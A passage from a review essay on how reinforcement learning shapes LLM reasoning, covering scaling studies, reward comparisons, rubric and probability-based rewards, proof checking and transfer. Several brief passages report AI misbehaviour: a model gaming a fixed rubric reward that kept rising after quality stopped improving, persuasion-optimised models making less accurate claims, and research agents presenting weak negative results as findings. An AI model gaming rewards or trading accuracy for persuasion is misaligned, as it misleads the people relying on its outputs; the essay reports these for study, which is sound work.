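A successor study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), varied the training problems and the starting model. One copy of Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. After 200 steps, an S-shaped curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) fit the results about equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. Chance may explain part of this difference, but the results show that both curves can fit a short run well without showing whether a ceiling is near.

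Predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning. Results also depended on the starting model. After Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had more control over the starting model because they trained small chess models from scratch, with pre-training budgets that varied by a factor of 1,000. For models of the same size, more pre-training consistently improved performance after fine-tuning, when reinforcement learning began. The value of written reasoning also depended on scale. In larger models, fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave a higher pass@16 than fine-tuning on the moves alone.

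The number of different training problems may matter less. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes a study of Qwen2.5 models in which reusing problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. That result covers only the number of mathematics problems, not the move into new subjects or the quality of the problems. Quality may still matter, since dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' tests, although their abstract lists the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect speed.

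### The same compute with other rewards

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, made the comparison that ScaleRL lacks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each of five rewards, using roughly equal compute for each. The table shows the best average pass@1 for each reward on GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 70.8% |
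| Correct answer in the right form | 69.8% |
| Partial credit from fixed rules | 70.2% |
| Cheap approximation of a step scorer | 70.8% |
| Step scorer with 7 billion parameters | 71.4% |

The gap between the best and worst rewards is eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. But such a small gap is weak evidence that the source of the reward doesn't matter, because Wilhelm and Kao trained only a small set of added parameters, sampled two attempts per problem and ran few repeats. They also had no run with random rewards, so they can't rule out that all five rewards brought out the same habits their Qwen model already had.

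Their accounting is more useful than their ranking. They divide the total compute into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{attempts}} + C_{\text{updates}} + C_{\text{scoring}}$$

An answer checker uses almost no compute, while a large step scorer uses compute that could have gone to more attempts or updates. In the runs with the highest training reward, updates took about 72% of the compute with rule-based rewards and 44% with the real step scorer. Runs can therefore differ greatly in compute despite having the same number of training steps, or in the amount of practice despite using the same compute.

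### Better training or longer answers?

Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement came from training and how much came from the extra text that reasoning models write. In an example from the first generation of these models, he found that reinforcement learning gave a notable boost even when the number of tokens stayed the same, but that chains of thought about 30 times as long gave a much larger one.

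This division depends on which change comes first. Suppose a model has these accuracies, which are invented:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 70% |

The total gain is 50 points. If training comes first, it adds 10 points and longer answers add 40. If longer answers come first, they add 5 points and training adds 45. Ord counts training first, so he credits longer answers with gains that needed both changes. He recognizes this dependence and writes that enabling longer chains of thought may be reinforcement learning's most important legacy. Length on its own can do harm, as Zhang and colleagues found when they inserted "Wait" into a base model's reasoning by a fixed rule.

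Ord also compares how much accuracy improves with more training and with more computation per answer. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of AIME accuracy for each, both covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more computation per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with more training. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so it takes 10,000 times as much training to match 100 times as much computation per answer.

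The 10,000 figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take a factor of about 4,300. OpenAI's chart for o3, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the training curve may also include some of the benefit of longer answers.

Ord also compares finished models and finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. The first comparison fits his rule, because o3 had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The second would fit if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so the comparison can't be used as evidence for the rule. In both cases, the newer model may also have had a different base model, different training problems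 or a better algorithm, and the test settings may have differed.

### Falling costs and larger tasks

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also make reinforcement learning improve performance faster. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's in Khatri and colleagues' comparison. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they show only that the slope can change.

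Epoch AI also gives an example of progress that longer answers can't explain. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. OpenAI may have changed the reward, the base model and the data between the two models, so the comparison can't show which of them was responsible.

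The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens each cost more. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen fast, although much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models.

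Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more tokens partly because they complete larger tasks, not only because they think longer about the same problem. A model that writes a whole program will produce more text than one that writes a single function, even if it thinks no longer about each line. Counting all the extra tokens as longer thinking would therefore overstate how much longer thinking contributed to progress.

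### Why the shares don't add up

A checkable reward lets developers use more compute without collecting more human judgements. At one minute per attempt, scoring R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts by hand would have taken one person about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. Without a reliable check, extra compute can do harm, as it did when models trained on their own majority votes collapsed. How much extra compute helps therefore depends on the signal, and even a good signal helps little if a developer can't run enough attempts to use it.

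Longer answers are also partly a result of the reward, because attempts that take time to explore and check can be right more often and so earn more reward. Other models can then be trained on these long answers, as they were on R1's, so the computation used to produce answers can also improve later training.

When causes depend on each other like this, the credit given to each can add up to more than the total gain. In the invented example, removing reinforcement learning lowers accuracy from 70% to 25%, a loss of 45 points, and removing long answers lowers it from 70% to 30%, a loss of 40. The losses add up to 85 points, although accuracy rose by only 50.

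### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes. A simple version would use two settings for each cause:

| Cause | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | random | correct |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 1× | 10× |
| Base model | 2024 | 2026 |
| Training problems | older set | newer set |
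| Limit on answer length | short | long |

This gives 32 combinations. Running each one three times to measure the effect of chance would take 96 runs. If the larger compute setting were 16,000 GPU-hours, as in many of Khatri and colleagues' tests, the total would be about 845,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as their entire study used. A well-chosen half of the combinations would be enough if no three causes interacted, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that.

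Even this design couldn't hold everything else fixed. A correct reward may lead to longer attempts than a random one, so runs with equal compute would contain different numbers of attempts. Using the same settings for both compute budgets would also put one at a disadvantage. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute.

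The 96 runs would take far more compute at the frontier. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, half of the runs would each need as much as pre-training a leading model. Outsiders also lack the unreleased base models and training problems. A large developer has both, but would have to use that compute on runs it expected to fail, including those with random rewards.

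A developer could answer the narrower question about training and answer length with far fewer resources, by testing saved stages of a single training run at several token limits each. This would replace the invented accuracies above with real ones. OpenAI's two charts for o1 come close, but one varies only training and the other only computation per answer, so they can't show how much the benefit of more training depends on the computation used per answer.

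## Is progress slower where answers cannot be checked?

Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction, but they don't test it well, because progress is hard to measure on tasks that are hard to check. AI has beaten experts at persuasion, which has no set of correct answers to check against. Researchers also keep finding substitutes for an answer checker, so the set of checkable tasks is growing.

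### Solved problems and rejected papers

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, show how fast a checkable skill can improve. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, because Epoch AI had found errors in many FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but they can't account for most of the rise.

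AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) have also beaten experts at some automatically scored programming tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

Open-ended research has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' manuscripts as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

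The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

This division seems to fit Wei's law, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether a finding matters. But the agents also failed at things a program could easily check. Both manuscripts broke the nine-page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The original papers also took months of work, so the length of the task may explain some of the failure.

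### The selection problem

Anyone with an answer key for training a model can also use it to score each new model on the same problems and plot the results. Kirgis and colleagues, however, needed days of an expert's time for each manuscript, and their method requires unpublished research that the agent can't look up. Two papers can show that agents failed in 2026, but they can't show how quickly agents are improving.

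Most evidence therefore comes from tasks that suit automatic scoring. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 earlier evaluations and demonstrations of AI research, of which 12 used automatic scores and three used human reviewers. Human review is also noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. This noise could easily hide a modest improvement in research ability. Yang and colleagues add that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people judging them may need a model's help to find the errors.

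This bias could hide either fast or slow progress. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, but they cite another paper for this and give no figures. Even a measured gap wouldn't show that the learning signal caused it. Developers may work harder on skills they can score, although one estimate cited in the paper is that open-ended requests make up 56% of real use.

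### Persuasion without an answer key

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the best counterexample to the idea that progress is slower where answers cannot be checked. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers raised donations to a charity by 6.6% of a £1 bonus, and AI raised them by 21.3% of the bonus.

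The study used standard models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and describes no special training in persuasion. In the opinion experiments, researchers prompted the models to persuade by providing information. The companies don't disclose everything they trained these models on, so feedback from users or human raters may have helped the models learn to persuade. But long reasoning learned from automatic checks doesn't seem to be necessary for persuasion, because the models included ChatGPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

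Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. A model can draw many of these claims from its pre-training without ever being rewarded for persuading anyone.

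The result therefore shows that AI can outperform experts at a task without an answer key, but not that progress on such tasks is as fast as in mathematics, because it compares AI with people rather than newer models with older ones.

Persuasion is also partly checkable, since researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicts changes of opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted change. This increased the effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, while fine-tuning on 9,000 persuasive conversations made no significant difference. For leading commercial models, choosing replies this way added only 0.6 points.

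Rewarding a model for persuasion can encourage the wrong behavior even when persuasion is measured accurately. The 2025 study found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 study, AI's persuasive effect on people who answered a later survey fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A reward based on people's opinions straight after the conversation would therefore mostly measure an effect that fades.

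### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a list of things that a good response should do. It gives a judging model something more specific to look for than overall quality. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions in medicine and science:

1. A stronger model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
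3. The model in training writes 16 responses.
4. A judging model scores each response against the rubric, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.

In one version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. If *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the criterion's weight, the reward is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

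Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one would score 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating instead of using fixed weights.

The table shows scores on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The models had trained on other HealthBench questions.

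| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat a judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The best rubrics have a clearer lead, which depends on starting from a good answer. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. Better evidence is a relative gain of up to 7% over training on the judge's rating alone on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have definite answers.

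A fixed rubric can also stop being useful. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and found that the reward from a fixed rubric kept rising after the stories had stopped improving. Their method, RcRL, changes the rubric during training:

1. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, judging one criterion at a time.
2. Each story's reward for a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins.
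3. Every 100 steps, training adds a criterion. The newest gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally.

The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, a test judged by GPT-5.2, they beat the original model's stories 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Human judges preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to write what other models rate highly. But on another writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3.

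Using several judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Adding checkable questions may be more useful. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for the rest. The combination worked better than either method alone.

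### Turning writing into a game

Researchers can also build a checkable outcome into an open-ended task. SpyRL does this with a game, described by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026). Several players, all language models, summarize a document or write a story from a prompt. One of them, the spy, sees the material with important parts missing. The players then read all the results and vote on who the spy was. The program running the game has a record of which player was the spy, so it can reward correct votes. A player whose writing attracts suspicion receives less reward, which encourages complete and coherent work.

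Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred stories from a Qwen3 model trained with SpyRL to those from the original model 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. The outlet doesn't specify whether the model was Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. The game still rewards only a substitute for quality. It can detect when a story leaves something out, but a dull story may be as complete as a good one.

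### How likely is the right answer?

Some questions have a right answer that can be worded in too many ways for a simple program to check. If a reference answer is available, the model's own probabilities can replace the checker:

1. The model reasons about the question.
2. The reference answer takes the place of the model's own answer.
3. The model computes how likely it would have been to write the reference answer after that reasoning.
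4. Training rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and reference answer *y*\*, the reward is:

$$r = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If only one wording of the answer is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from an exact check. Suppose the model would give the right answer 30% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. An exact checker would return a reward of 1 for 30% of the answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree would return 0.3 every time, which makes its signal less noisy.

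On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model as the verifier gave 47.0%, so removing the verifier barely lowered the score.

The probability of a whole answer can depend too much on one unexpected token. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the whole answer five times as likely. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the average of the token probabilities, which in this example rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. It also subtracts the average the reference answer would get without any reasoning, so that the model doesn't get credit for an easy answer when its reasoning added nothing.

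RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four general benchmarks from 44.9% to 56.1%. A method with a specially trained verifier model reached 54.8%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 52.2%, so some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning to answer questions properly.

These methods don't need a checker, but they still need a right answer, so they suit a chemistry question with an awkwardly worded answer much better than a request for a story. Like other outcome rewards, they don't check whether the reasoning is sound. *P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, therefore adds scores for individual reasoning steps when every attempt at a question fails.

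### Checking proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how it later trained a model to grade them:

1. A grader learns to find problems in written proofs.
2. A further check tests whether the problems it reports are real, because a grader can invent faults.
3. A proof-writing model learns to produce proofs that score well and to fix faults before it submits them.
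4. As its proofs become harder to judge, DeepSeek spends more computing power on grading them. The resulting labels train a better grader without more human work.

DeepSeek reports strong performance on competition mathematics. This shows that a task can become more checkable, but it also makes Wei's law harder to test. If AI improves at a task only after someone builds a good check, a supporter of the law can count the improvement as evidence for it, and can class any task that stays difficult as not yet checkable.

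A formal proof checker is stricter than a learned grader. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language called Lean, and software checks whether each step follows, so the system can learn from its successful proofs without anyone reading them.

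A proof checker still can't catch a problem that was mistranslated into formal language. A careless translation could produce a theorem about even primes greater than 2, and because no such numbers exist, almost any claim about them is true and easy to prove. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that recorded 4,833 faults, 398 of which software could prove. Trivially true statements made scores too high, and statements that were impossible to prove made them too low. In one system that translated answers into formal language before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. Most of the uncertainty is in the translation, which someone still has to check.

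### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

If skills learned from checkable problems carried over to other work, developers would need fewer substitutes for answer checking. *RLPR* compares models that started from Qwen2.5-7B. Its general score averages four benchmarks that cover science and other subjects.

| Training | Subject of the training problems | General | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
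| None | – | 44.9% | 63.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, rule-based checks | mathematics | 52.6% | 76.3% |
| Rule-based checks | other subjects | 54.7% | 76.5% |
| RLPR | other subjects | 56.1% | 78.0% |

Training on mathematics improved general scores nearly as much as training on other subjects whose answers were checked in the same way. Training on other subjects also improved mathematics scores, which suggests that the models learned something common to both. But this could be as simple as finishing an answer and presenting it clearly. Some of the models also came from different teams, so the training subject isn't the only difference between them.

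Studies from 2026 differ on how reliable such transfer is. Hou and colleagues' model improved on other kinds of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics, while Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the effect often depended on the starting model. A poor signal can also damage skills outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with a faulty checker.

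Nearly all these tests have definite answers, so they provide little evidence about writing, advice or research. R1-Zero is more informative, because it was trained only on checkable problems and did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 on open-ended requests. Its skill at mathematics was not enough to make it good at answering them. R1 improved greatly on such requests at the end of its training, when that training included feedback on open-ended answers.

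Transfer between open-ended tasks may be easier. In the SpyRL experiments, training on summaries improved stories and training on stories improved summaries. The game also improved mathematics scores, but it included mathematical material, so those gains aren't clear evidence of transfer from writing.
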